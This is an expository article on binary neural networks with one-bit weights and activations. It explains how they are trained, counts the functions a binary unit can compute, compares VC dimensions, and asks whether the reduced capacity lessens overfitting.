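# Binary neural networks: what one-bit weights and activations cost in expressive power, and whether the limit reduces overfitting

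## What a binary network is and what overfitting means

A binary neural network is a neural network in which every weight, and the output of every hidden unit, takes one of only two values, usually −1 and +1. Ordinary, full-precision networks store the same quantities as 16- or 32-bit numbers. Researchers began to train binary networks in the mid-2010s so that deep learning could run on phones and small chips. One bit takes 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit number, and multiplying by −1 or +1 needs no multiplier circuit. However, a binary network can compute fewer functions than a full-precision network of the same size. Researchers disagree about whether this limit is only a drawback. Some hold that it helps binary networks do better on new data, because a network that can compute fewer functions may also have fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. Others attribute the improvement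 to noise from rounding, and others think binary networks mostly just learn less.

### From one unit to a binary layer

A unit takes a list of numbers a₁, …, aₘ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products: s = w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ. It then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to s. A hidden layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs, each with its own weights, and pass their outputs to another layer. Most full-precision networks use an activation function such as max(0, s), which preserves the size of s when s is positive. A binary unit outputs +1 if s reaches a threshold and −1 if it does not, and discards everything else about s. For each input, a layer of n binary units produces a string of n signs, called the hidden code, and there are only 2ⁿ possible codes.

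When the weights and the incoming values are both −1 or +1, each product is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. A chip can store +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, compare the two strings of bits with a single logic operation (XNOR), and count the matches; s is twice the number of matches minus n. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) replaced most of a network's run-time arithmetic in this way. Many later designs also multiply all the weights of a layer by one shared real number c, so the weights become −c and +c. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (Bonin, 2026) sets c to the average size of the layer's starting weights.

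A binary network in the full sense has both restrictions, but a network can have just one. In a binary-weight network, only the weights take two values, and the units still output real numbers. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) studied the opposite case, real weights with two-valued outputs. Its units output 1 or 0 at random, with probabilities that depend on the weighted sum.

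Binary activations are much harder to train than binary weights, so findings about networks with only binary weights may not apply when the activations are binary too. In *Layerwise Progressive Freezing*, Smith and Islam (2026) started with continuous-valued networks and made them binary piece by piece during training. When they made only the weights binary, the order of conversion hardly mattered. When they made the activations binary as well, converting from input to output worked, but converting from output to input left the network near chance accuracy. They attribute the failure to the sign function, whose slope is zero, so converted units block the learning signal to earlier layers.

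### How training works

Ordinary training repeats three steps. The forward pass runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Then every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails with binary values because a weight that must be −1 or +1 cannot take a small step, and because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the gradient passed back through it is zero almost everywhere. The method from 2015 and 2016, still the usual one, works around both problems.

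Training keeps a real number for each weight, called the latent weight, and uses it only to decide which of the two values the weight takes. Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) explain in *BinaryConnect* that this number is needed because gradient steps are tiny and noisy, and the noise averages out only when many steps are added up with enough precision.

The forward pass rounds each latent weight w to +1 or −1. Deterministic rounding takes the sign of w. Stochastic rounding draws +1 with probability (w + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise, so a latent weight of 0.4 becomes +1 with probability 0.7, and the draws equal 0.4 on average. Stochastic rounding is awkward in hardware because it needs random bits, and Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues mostly used the sign.

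Before a hidden unit rounds its sum s, batch normalisation subtracts the sum's average over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, a different paper with the same title, explain that training needs this step because the useful gradients come only from sums between −1 and +1. After training, normalising s and taking the sign is equivalent to comparing s with a fixed threshold for each unit.

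The true gradient of the sign function is zero, so the backward pass uses a biased substitute called the straight-through estimator. If g is the gradient with respect to the rounded value, the estimator assigns g to the value before rounding if that value lay between −1 and +1, and zero otherwise. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in 2013, and later authors credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016) offers a justification for units that round their normalised sum x stochastically. The output of such a unit equals x cut off at −1 and +1, plus a random error that averages zero. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so in a wide layer the errors largely cancel, and the backward pass can ignore them and differentiate the cut-off x. That derivative is 1 between −1 and +1 and 0 outside, which is the estimator. Most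 binary networks round deterministically, and for them the argument is closer to an analogy. The term "straight-through estimator" is also used loosely, and *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates the crude substitution of a constant slope from an estimator that follows from a probabilistic model of the unit.

In a small example of the whole update, a hidden unit has four binary inputs and is trained with deterministic rounding and a learning rate of 0.2 (the factor that sets the size of each step).

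| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Latent weight | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.97 |
| Binary weight | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient for the weight | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| New latent weight | −0.03 | −0.52 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| New binary weight | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The products add up to 0. Suppose the batch average of this sum is −0.6 and its standard deviation is 2. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the normalised sum is 0.3 and the unit outputs +1. Suppose also that the layers above send back a gradient of 0.8, which means that lowering the output would reduce the loss. Since 0.3 lies between −1 and +1, the straight-through estimator passes the 0.8 through unchanged. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives 0.4, and multiplying that by each input gives the gradients in the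 table. Each latent weight moves by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 against its gradient. The fourth would reach 1.05, but training clips it to 1, because latent weights could otherwise grow without limit and without affecting the binary weights. Only the first weight changes sign. The sum is now −2, which normalises to −0.7 with the same average and standard deviation, so the output falls to −1, as the update intended. If the normalised sum had been 1.3, the estimator would have returned zero and no weight would have moved.

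Three of the four latent weights moved without changing what the unit computes. Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) build on this in *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, splitting the latent weight into a sign, which is the actual weight, and a magnitude, which they call inertia. In the example, the fourth weight would now need thirteen steps of the same size in the opposite direction to flip, and the first would flip back after one. *BinaryConnect* had described the binary weight as a rounded version of the real one. Helwegen and colleagues tested that view by running trained binary networks with the latent weights in place of the binary ones. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, on both training and validation data, when it should have risen if the binary weights were rough copies of better real weights. A latent weight is better understood as part of the optimiser's state. Bonin counts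 97 bits of training state for each binary weight under the usual method, so a model with 100 million weights takes 12.5 megabytes to store and about 1.2 gigabytes to train. Bonin's own method replaces the latent weight with a counter of 2 to 8 bits.

Most binary networks are only partly binary. Image pixels arrive as 8-bit numbers, and designers commonly keep the weights of the first and last layers at full precision. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues binarised both layers and handled the pixels one bit at a time, but Smith and Islam described full-precision first and last layers as standard practice in 2026. In language models, the equivalent parts are the embeddings (the table that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers) and the output layer. In Bonin's largest model on a 50,000-fragment vocabulary, the full-precision parts hold 51.5 million parameters, 2.7 times as many as the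 binary core. A comparison between a "binary" and a full-precision network has to account for what these parts contribute.

### Overfitting and capacity

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network overfits when it fits its training examples in ways that do not hold for new ones, so training error is low and the gap is wide. It underfits when it does badly even on its training examples.

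A smaller gap between accuracy in training and accuracy on new data can accompany worse performance. For example, a network with 99% accuracy in training and 88% on new data has an eleven-point gap, but it is better than one with 86% and 85%, whose gap is one point. A restriction that only makes the training data harder to fit will also narrow the gap, so showing that binarisation helps against overfitting requires showing that accuracy on new data holds up or improves.

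What a network can fit depends on its capacity, and the word covers two things. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define representational capacity as the set of functions a model can express for some value of its parameters. Their effective capacity belongs to a learning algorithm 𝒜, which includes both the model and the way it is trained (so many passes through the data, such a learning rate):

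EC(𝒜) = { h : h ∈ 𝒜(D) for some dataset D }

It is the set of functions h that the algorithm reaches for at least one dataset. Gradient steps may never find a function even if some setting of the weights computes it.

Binary weights can only reduce the representational capacity of a fixed design, because real weights could also take the values −1 and +1. Their effect on effective capacity is much less clear, because the training procedure changes too. Two results show that effective capacity can change a lot even when the design is fixed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Smith and Islam raised the accuracy of a 50-layer binary network by 17.7 percentage points over the plain straight-through method by changing only when each layer became binary. The functions the network could represent stayed the same. Helwegen and colleagues trained a binary image classifier with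 their own optimiser, which flips a weight once the running average of its gradient passes a threshold. With the threshold at zero, accuracy on held-out images fell substantially as training went on, which they interpreted as overfitting to weak signals. A small positive threshold greatly improved the result. So binary networks can overfit, at least under some training rules, and changing the rule can fix it.

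This distinction is central to the dispute over binary networks. If limited capacity prevents them from overfitting, the functions they can represent must be too few, or too hard to reach in training, to fit accidental patterns in the data. If they can still fit those patterns, any advantage on new data must have another cause, such as noise during training. If the straight-through estimator fails to find good settings that exist, the network underfits, and its small gap between training and test performance is not an advantage. By 2017, experiments on full-precision networks had already cast doubt on the older view that excess capacity leads to memorisation and poor generalisation. Zhang and colleagues had shown that ordinary networks could fit pure noise without substantially longer training, although the same kind of network generalises well on real data. Building on that result, Arpit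 and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise, and that some regularisers, techniques that restrain a network during training, can reduce the fitting of noise without hurting performance on real data. Rounding to one bit might have a similar effect, but their experiments did not test it.

### Where the idea came from and where it stands

Researchers first turned to binary networks to save space and power in hardware. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv recall that most people expected extremely low precision to ruin a network's performance, until Soudry and colleagues trained networks in 2014 that were binary in use, though not during training. BinaryConnect followed in 2015 with binary weights in the forward and backward passes of training. It notes that multipliers take the most space and power in a digital neural network, and that its method removes about two thirds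 of the multiplications in training. The 2016 papers added binary activations. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv cite energy estimates of 3.7 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers and 0.03 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers.

As a by-product, the rounding in BinaryConnect's experiments raised the loss on the training data and lowered the error on held-out images. BinaryConnect compared this effect to dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv wrote only that the noise from rounding "might help to avoid overfitting".

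By late 2026, some large language models use low-bit weights. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) introduced a model with 27 billion weights of −1 or +1 that takes 3.9 gigabytes, against roughly 54 at 16 bits. It also introduced a larger version with ternary weights (−1, 0 or +1), which in theory need log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits each. Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, measured 29 ternary models and found that zeros make up as much as 51.5% of the weights, so the sparsest model can be stored in 1.485 bits per weight. The newest ternary model, described in PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* in November, scores 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while its full-precision parent scores 80.6. These models restrict the weights, and they are converted from trained full-precision models. *Post-Training Ternarization of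 Qwen3-4B* (2026) contrasts this approach with BitNet, which is trained with low-bit weights from the start. A converted model keeps much of what its parent learned at full precision, so its scores are weak evidence about how one-bit training affects overfitting. The language models with binary weights and activations in Bonin's experiments are far smaller, and the largest binary core has 19 million parameters.

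Two questions remain. The first is how much expressive power a network loses when its weights and activations are reduced to one bit each, and how many extra units it needs to recover that power. The second is whether the loss of expressive power, or the noise from rounding, makes a network more accurate on data it has not seen.

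## What a one-bit hidden layer can no longer represent

Binary weights restrict the sums that a hidden unit can form, and binary activations pass only one bit of each sum to the next layer. These losses are separate, and how large they appear depends heavily on the measure used.

### How many functions one unit can compute

Take a unit with n inputs, each −1 or +1, and n weights, each −1 or +1. Its threshold θ may be any real number, as it may in a binary network that uses batch normalisation. If the string of inputs differs from the string of weights in d places, then n − d of the products are +1 and d are −1, and the sum is

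s = (n − d) − d = n − 2d.

The number d is the Hamming distance between the two strings. The unit outputs +1 when n − 2d ≥ θ, or equivalently when d ≤ (n − θ)/2. It therefore accepts exactly the input strings in a ball of radius r = (n − θ)/2 centred on its weight string, and the threshold θ only sets r.

We can count the functions by counting the balls. There are 2ⁿ possible centres, and each has n possible radii r, from 0 to n − 1, which gives n × 2ⁿ balls. There are also two constant functions, which are the same for every centre. The unit accepts nothing if r is below 0 and everything if r is n. The total is n × 2ⁿ + 2, provided that no two of the n × 2ⁿ balls contain the same strings.

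Different weights or radii always give different balls, provided the radius r is less than the number of inputs n. A larger radius takes in more strings, so balls with different radii differ in size. In a ball of radius r, an accepted string that agrees with the weight at a given position can differ from the weights in up to r of the other n − 1 positions, while an accepted string that disagrees there can differ in at most r − 1 of them. The strings that agree outnumber those that disagree by the number of ways to choose r positions out of n − 1, which is at least one. A majority vote over the accepted strings at each position therefore recovers every weight, so two different weight strings cannot give the same ball.

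A unit with real weights and a real threshold can compute any linear threshold function, which is any function that splits the input strings in two with a flat boundary. Exact counts of these functions exist for small numbers of inputs.

| Inputs | Functions with real weights | Functions with binary weights | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 104 | 26 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,882 | 66 | 3.5% |
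| 5 | 94,572 | 162 | 0.17% |

With nine inputs the two counts are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ and 4,610.

For larger units it is easier to compare the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. A binary-weight unit needs almost exactly n + log₂ n bits. For real weights, Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, settled a question open since the 1960s by proving that the number is n² − log₂(n!) + 1, with an error that vanishes as n grows. At n = 1,000, a real-weight unit needs about 991,500 bits and a binary-weight unit about 1,010. Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Neuronal Capacity*, give an intuition for the n² term: about n input strings lie closest to the boundary and fix its position, and specifying each of them takes n bits.

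The same paper shows that nearly all of a real-weight unit's variety comes from having weights of different sizes, which one-bit weights cannot have. A unit keeps about n² − n bits if its weights must all be positive but can differ in size, and only about n if they must all be the same size but can differ in sign.

The thousandfold gap overstates what a practical network gives up, because the n² figure assumes weights of unlimited precision. A unit with 1,000 weights and a threshold, each stored in 16 bits, has 16,016 bits of settings, so it can compute at most 2^16,016 functions. Compared with that unit, a binary unit with as many weights loses at most a factor of about 16 in capacity, measured in bits.

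A count of functions also doesn't measure how far a lost function lies from the nearest one that survives. *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) addresses this by treating the weights as a vector in n-dimensional space and calculating how far it turns when each weight is replaced by its sign. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the cosine of the angle approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as n grows, so the vector turns by about 37 degrees. That is close for a high-dimensional space, where two unrelated vectors are nearly always about 90 degrees apart. Still, on random inputs and with a threshold of zero, two units whose weights are 37 degrees apart have weighted sums of opposite sign about 37/180 of the time, or on one input in five.

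Anderson and Berg trained a binary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and found that the sums produced by its latent weights and its binary weights correlated strongly. Very few of these sums differed in sign outside the first layer, which reads raw pixels and which they recommended leaving continuous. When they shuffled the inputs to each layer, the correlation in the higher layers fell substantially, so the agreement came partly from weights that had lined up with the main directions in the data. Because the latent weights developed alongside their rounded versions, the experiment shows that training can find weights that rounding harms little, but not that every useful full-precision unit has a good binary approximation.

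### The missing zero

In the table, real weights give 14 functions at n = 2 and binary weights give 10. The four missing functions each copy or reverse one input and ignore the other.

A binary-weight unit cannot ignore any of its inputs unless its output is constant. Suppose the unit accepts a string when at most r inputs differ from their weights. If exactly r of all the inputs but one differ, the unit accepts when the remaining input agrees with its weight and rejects otherwise, so that input decides the output. The number of settings in which an input decides the output is the same for every input, so all inputs have equal influence.

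Of the 78 missing functions at n = 3, 30 ignore at least one input. The other 48 use all three inputs but need unequal weights, such as the function that outputs +1 if the first input is +1 or both of the others are (weights 2, 1 and 1, with a threshold of 0). Ternary weights, which add the value 0, recover all 30 functions that ignore an input but none of the other 48, for a total of 56 out of 104. A unit with ternary weights and a free threshold can compute 2n × 3ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 functions, which is all 14 at n = 2 but only 812 of the 94,572 at n = 5. At n = 1,000, specifying one of these functions takes about 1,594 bits, against 1,010 for binary weights. The number of bits still grows linearly with n.

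Trained ternary models set many of their weights to zero. In the 29 language models that Dubey measured, the share of zeros ranges from 29.7% to 51.5%, and 27 of the models exceed the one third that equal use of the three values would give. The lowest share belongs to Bonsai 27B, the converted model described earlier. Models trained with ternary weights from the start cluster near 40%, with 42.2% in BitNet b1.58 (2 billion parameters) and between 38.7% and 41.0% in the nine TriLM models. These shares are an imperfect measure of how many inputs a unit is better off without, because they also depend on the cut-off below which a method rounds a latent weight to zero. Even so, binary weights would force each of those connections to full strength. If a unit had 42% zeros and its inputs were independent and either −1 or +1, then 42% of the variation in its binary sum would come from inputs that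 the ternary version left out.

*TernaryLM* (2026) tests this more directly in a 12-layer language model. Between 45% and 62% of the weights in each layer were zero, with the highest shares in the middle layers. Limiting the same model to weights of −1 and +1 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 58.4 to 72.2. Removing each layer's learned scale instead raised it to 67.3. The binary version also used only 1 bit per weight, against about 1.58 for the ternary one, so this single comparison in one small model cannot separate the effect of losing the zero from the effect of having less storage.

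### How a layer divides up its inputs

The effect of binary weights on a whole layer is easiest to see when the input is a point in the plane, given by two real coordinates. Each threshold unit splits the plane along a straight line and outputs +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The lines from a layer of m units divide the plane into cells, and two points have the same hidden code exactly when they lie in the same cell.

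With real weights the lines can run in any direction, so each new line can cross all the earlier ones at separate points. The first line divides the plane in two. The tenth line, for example, can cross the other nine, which cut it into ten pieces. Each piece splits an existing cell in two, so the tenth line adds ten cells. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 cells. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) gives the general formula, which is that m units in n dimensions make at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) cells, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m.

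With weights of −1 or +1, a unit's line is either x + y = θ or x − y = θ, apart from which side counts as positive. The ten lines can therefore run in only two diagonal directions, and lines that run in the same direction never cross. If a of the lines run one way and b the other, they form a grid of (a + 1)(b + 1) cells. The grid is largest when a and b are both 5, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 cells. That is 20 fewer than real weights allow, because there are 20 pairs of parallel lines and each pair would otherwise have added one cell by crossing.

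A vertical boundary needs the weights 1 and 0. Binary weights can't be 0, so a binary layer can only approximate a vertical boundary with a staircase of diagonal steps. Ternary weights include 0, which adds the horizontal and vertical directions. Ten lines spread as evenly as possible over these four directions include 8 parallel pairs, so they make at most 48 cells.

This loss is smaller in many dimensions than in the plane. Unless the thresholds make too many boundaries meet at one point, the number of cells equals the number of groups of units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the ten diagonal lines this gives 1 + 10 + 25 = 36, counting the empty group as one. In many dimensions, vectors of random signs are almost always independent. Xie proved that r of them in n dimensions, with r at most n − 1, are dependent with a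 probability of about r(r − 1)/2ⁿ. For 99 vectors in 100 dimensions this is less than 10⁻²⁶. A layer with random binary weights and many real-valued inputs therefore makes nearly as many cells as a real-weight layer of the same width, but it has less control over where the boundaries go. A real-weight unit can tilt its boundary slightly to pass between two nearby points, while a binary-weight unit can only shift its boundary sideways or flip a weight, which turns the boundary by a fixed amount.

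### What gets through a binary activation

Binary activations limit how much information a layer can pass on, whatever its weights. A layer of m binary units can produce at most 2ᵐ different codes, so it passes on at most m bits. Ten binary units have at most 1,024 codes, and a two-dimensional input can produce no more than 56 of them. Ten units with 16-bit outputs could pass on up to 160 bits.

Every later layer receives only the code, so if two inputs have the same code in some layer, the network gives them the same output. If the two inputs belong to different classes, the network gets at least one of them wrong, whatever the later weights are.

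A narrow layer also limits what later layers can compute. Baldi and Vershynin's 2019 paper shows that if only K different strings can reach a real-weight threshold unit with n inputs, the unit can compute at most Kⁿ different functions, a capacity of n log₂ K bits. A unit with 1,000 binary inputs has a capacity of about a million bits if all input strings are possible. If some earlier layer has only ten binary units, at most 1,024 strings can reach the unit, and its capacity is at most 10,000 bits.

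Depth does not make up for a narrow first layer either. Along a straight line through the input space, each first-layer unit changes its output at most once, because the line crosses the unit's flat boundary at most once. A first layer of m units therefore produces at most m + 1 codes (combinations of outputs) along the line. Later layers can assign any value to each code, but they cannot vary the output along a stretch of the line that has a single code. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the accuracy of Heaviside networks, whose units output 0 or 1 according to a threshold. If a continuous target function ranges over an interval of length R, every such network with m first-layer units has a worst-case error of at least R/(2(m + 1)), whatever its depth. For a target that ranges from 0 to 1 and ten first-layer units, the error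 is at least 1/22, or about 4.5% of the range. With the activation max(0, s), by contrast, adding layers of the same width improves the approximation.

The m-bit limit doesn't restrict classification much. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible codes, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. The limit also doesn't rule out memorisation by itself, because 21 binary units have more than two million codes, enough to give a separate one to each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, and practical layers have hundreds or thousands of units. A narrow enough layer would force a network to discard details of its inputs, but layers of ordinary width have ample capacity to keep them. The argument for parsimonious representations depends on how much of that capacity is used after training, which is a question about mutual information.

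### Real-valued paths around the threshold

Many binary networks avoid the m-bit limit by letting real numbers bypass the threshold. *Bi-Real Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known design and attributes earlier binary networks' poor accuracy on ImageNet to their low representational capacity. Its networks are convolutional, so each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, producing a grid of outputs called a feature map.

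Liu and colleagues count the configurations that a feature map can take at each stage. A binary map of 14 × 14 positions and 32 channels has 6,272 entries, so it has 2^6272 configurations. A unit that reads a 3 × 3 patch across all 32 channels adds 288 products, each −1 or +1. The sum is an even number from −288 to 288, so it can take 289 values. A map of 6,272 such sums therefore has 289^6272 configurations. Taking signs reduces this to 2^6272, which cuts the capacity of each entry from about 8.2 bits to 1.

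Their remedy is a shortcut connection, which adds the sign function's real-valued inputs to the real-valued, normalised sums that the binary weights produce from its outputs. The result goes to both the next sign function and the next shortcut. Each entry now combines two numbers with 289 possible values each, so the count becomes (289²)^6272. The shortcut has no weights and requires one extra addition per entry.

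This count includes configurations that the layer cannot produce. Once the weights are fixed, the sums depend only on the binary map below them, so without a shortcut there can be at most 2^6272 different maps of sums, however many values each sum can take. The shortcut helps because the numbers on it never pass through a sign function. Real-valued results from early layers can reach the last layer by repeated addition, and two inputs with the same hidden code at some layer can still differ on the shortcut.

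The 18-layer Bi-Real Net classified 56.4% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess, about 5 percentage points more than XNOR-Net, an earlier binary design. Versions with 34 and 152 layers reached 62.2% and 64.5%. Liu and colleagues also changed the training method, using a closer approximation to the slope of the sign function and better initial weights, so the shortcuts may not account for all 5 points.

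Theory supports the idea that such paths change what depth can do. Kong and colleagues proved that the limit on threshold networks disappears if the network has skip connections or some linear units, which output their sums without a threshold. For functions of one input with a bounded slope, the worst-case error of a plain threshold network with L layers of p units each cannot fall below the order of 1/p, however large L is. With skip connections in every layer, it falls to the order of 1/(Lp²), apart from logarithmic factors. For 10 layers of 100 units, these rates are 1/100 and 1/100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

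A network with real-valued shortcuts still has binary weights and multiplies only signs, and researchers generally call it binary. But its later layers receive information that its hidden codes don't contain. An argument that binary networks generalise well because their codes are small applies to plain designs, and extending it to Bi-Real Net and its successors would require further evidence.

### VC dimension

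By the measure that much of the classical theory of overfitting relies on, one-bit weights lose almost no expressive power, although the counts so far suggest a drastic restriction.

Each of p input points can be labelled +1 or −1, so the set has 2ᵖ possible labellings. A unit shatters the set if it can produce all of them by changing its weights and threshold. The unit's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. It only has to shatter one set of that size, not every one.

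A unit with n real weights and a free threshold has a VC dimension of n + 1. For binary weights, counting gives an upper limit. Shattering p points takes at least 2ᵖ different functions, and the unit has only n × 2ⁿ + 2, so p is at most about n + log₂ n. For 1,000 inputs this limit is 1,009, compared with exactly 1,001 for real weights. The counting limit is slightly too high, because a real-weight unit can shatter any set that a binary-weight unit can. Mertens and Engel (1996) show in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* that the binary-weight unit's VC dimension is exactly n + 1, the same as for real weights.

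Their proof uses one string of inputs that are all −1, and n further strings, each with a single +1 in a different position. Let the wanted labels be σ₀ for the first string and σ₁, …, σₙ for the others. Each weight is the label of the string with its +1 in that position, and the threshold is −σ₀ − (σ₁ + … + σₙ). For the first string, the sum minus the threshold is σ₀, which has the right sign. For string i it is 2σᵢ + σ₀, which has the sign of σᵢ because 2σᵢ is larger in magnitude than σ₀. Every labelling of the n + 1 strings is therefore possible.

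The construction depends on the threshold, which can be as large as n + 1. Mertens and Engel remark that so large a threshold defeats the purpose of cheap hardware, but binary networks with batch normalisation do have such thresholds, so the result applies to them. For units without a free threshold, Mertens (1996), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron* (the physicists' name for a unit with weights of −1 or +1), proved that the VC dimension lies between (n + 3)/2 and n when the number of inputs is odd. A real-weight unit has a VC dimension of n, so the loss is less than half. Exhaustive search gave 4, 7 and 7 for n = 5, 7 and 9.

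Whole networks show a similar pattern. The VC dimension of a network of threshold units with W real weights can grow as W log W. With binary weights it cannot exceed W plus a small allowance for the thresholds, since W binary weights have only 2^W settings. For a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which has about a million weights, the classical upper limit is about 23 million with real weights and the limit is about 1.01 million with binary weights, a ratio of about 23.

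That comparison changes only the weights and keeps the threshold activations. Lifting the one-bit limit on activations as well can matter more in a deep network. Kong and colleagues consider a network with L layers of width p, which has roughly W = Lp² weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its VC dimension is at most about W if all units are thresholds, and about W × L if a fixed fraction of the units in each layer are linear. With 50 layers, the second figure is up to 50 times the first.

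For a single unit, the two measures disagree because the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points the unit can label in every possible way, while the count is the number of ways it can label all 2ⁿ possible input strings. The VC dimension constrains the count only loosely. Sauer's lemma, a standard result, gives an upper limit on the number of functions that a unit with a given VC dimension can compute. The count also has a lower limit, because shattering n + 1 points takes at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ functions. For 1,000 inputs and a VC dimension of 1,001, the lower limit is 1,001 bits and the upper limit is about 992,500 bits. The binary-weight unit, at 1,010 bits, is close to the lower limit, and the real-weight unit, at 991,500 bits, is close to the upper one.

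A real-weight unit can produce the same number of labellings for every set of points of a given size in general position, so if it shatters one such set, it shatters them all. For binary weights, Mertens and Engel found that the number depends on the set, and that the sets that determine the VC dimension are unusual, like the neatly arranged strings in their proof. On typical points a binary-weight unit produces far fewer labellings, which is why the number of random patterns it can store per weight differs clearly from the number for real weights, as covered in the section on memorisation.

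Classical upper bounds on the generalisation gap grow with the VC dimension, so they are no tighter for a unit with binary weights and a free threshold than for a unit with real weights, even though the binary-weight unit can represent almost none of the real-weight unit's functions. Binary weights may still reduce overfitting on ordinary data, where the points are typical rather than specially arranged, but the VC dimension cannot explain that reduction.

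## How far extra width and depth restore what is lost

A designer can try to make up for lost expressive power by making a binary network larger. Several binary units together can compute functions that no single unit can, and large enough binary networks can approximate a very wide class of functions. The number of extra units, layers or bits of storage needed varies enormously with the method.

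### Copying units

One binary unit cannot return the first of three binary inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, because it cannot ignore x₂ and x₃. Six hidden units and an output unit can. Three of the hidden units compute s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and each compares it with one of the thresholds −2, 0 and 2. Their outputs add up to s, which is always −3, −1, 1 or 3.

| s | Output, threshold −2 | Output, threshold 0 | Output, threshold 2 | Total |
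|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

The other three units apply the same thresholds to x₁ − x₂ − x₃, so their outputs add up to that value. All six outputs sum to 2x₁ because x₂ and x₃ cancel, so an output unit with six weights of +1 and a threshold of 0 returns x₁.

The same method works for any number of inputs. A sum of n signs can take n + 1 values, so n units with identical weights, each with its threshold in a different gap between neighbouring values, together preserve the exact sum.

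Hidden units are easier to work with than inputs because a designer can copy them. If a layer contains K identical copies of a unit, a unit in the next layer can weight each copy by +1 or −1, for a total weight of −K, −K + 2, and so on up to K. Two copies give totals of −2, 0 and 2, which are ternary weights scaled by 2. Fifteen copies give 16 evenly spaced values, as many as a 4-bit weight has, and a b-bit weight takes 2ᵇ − 1 copies.

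Copying units so that binary weights can replace higher-precision ones wastes storage. Fifteen binary weights have 32,768 possible settings, but their sum takes only 16 values, as many as a single 4-bit weight. If every hidden layer has 15 copies of each unit, each 4-bit weight between two hidden layers is replaced by 15 × 15 = 225 one-bit weights. Replacing a ternary weight takes only four one-bit weights.

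Copying also cannot recover everything real weights offer. Nearly all the functions that a unit with 1,000 real weights can compute need about 990 bits per weight, which would take roughly 2⁹⁹⁰ copies. Copying can realistically imitate weights of a few bits, and most useful full-precision networks seem to need no more than that.

### Depth instead of copies

When the weights must be precise, more layers can replace most of the copies. In *On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied networks whose units output max(0, s) at full precision and whose weights are all ½ or −½. A signal that passes through k connections of weight ½ shrinks to 2⁻ᵏ of its size. A weight of 0.625, which is ½ + ⅛, therefore needs two paths, one with a single connection and one with three.

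With paths for t binary places, this method approximates any weight between −1 and 1 to within 2⁻ᵗ, using at most 8t² + 4 connections in at most 2t − 1 layers. At t = 16 it needs up to 2,052 connections in up to 31 layers, while copying would take about 65,000 units. At t = 8 it may need 516 connections, and copying is simpler, with about 256 units.

Ding and colleagues used this result to bound the size of whole networks. Their target functions have d inputs between 0 and 1 and derivatives up to order n of size at most 1. To keep the error within ε, networks with two weight values need at most on the order of (1/ε)^(d/n) × log²(1/ε) weights. The best construction they knew for real weights needs (1/ε)^(d/n) × log(1/ε), so one-bit weights add a factor of log(1/ε). Compared with the smallest possible real-weight network, the factor is at most log⁵(1/ε).

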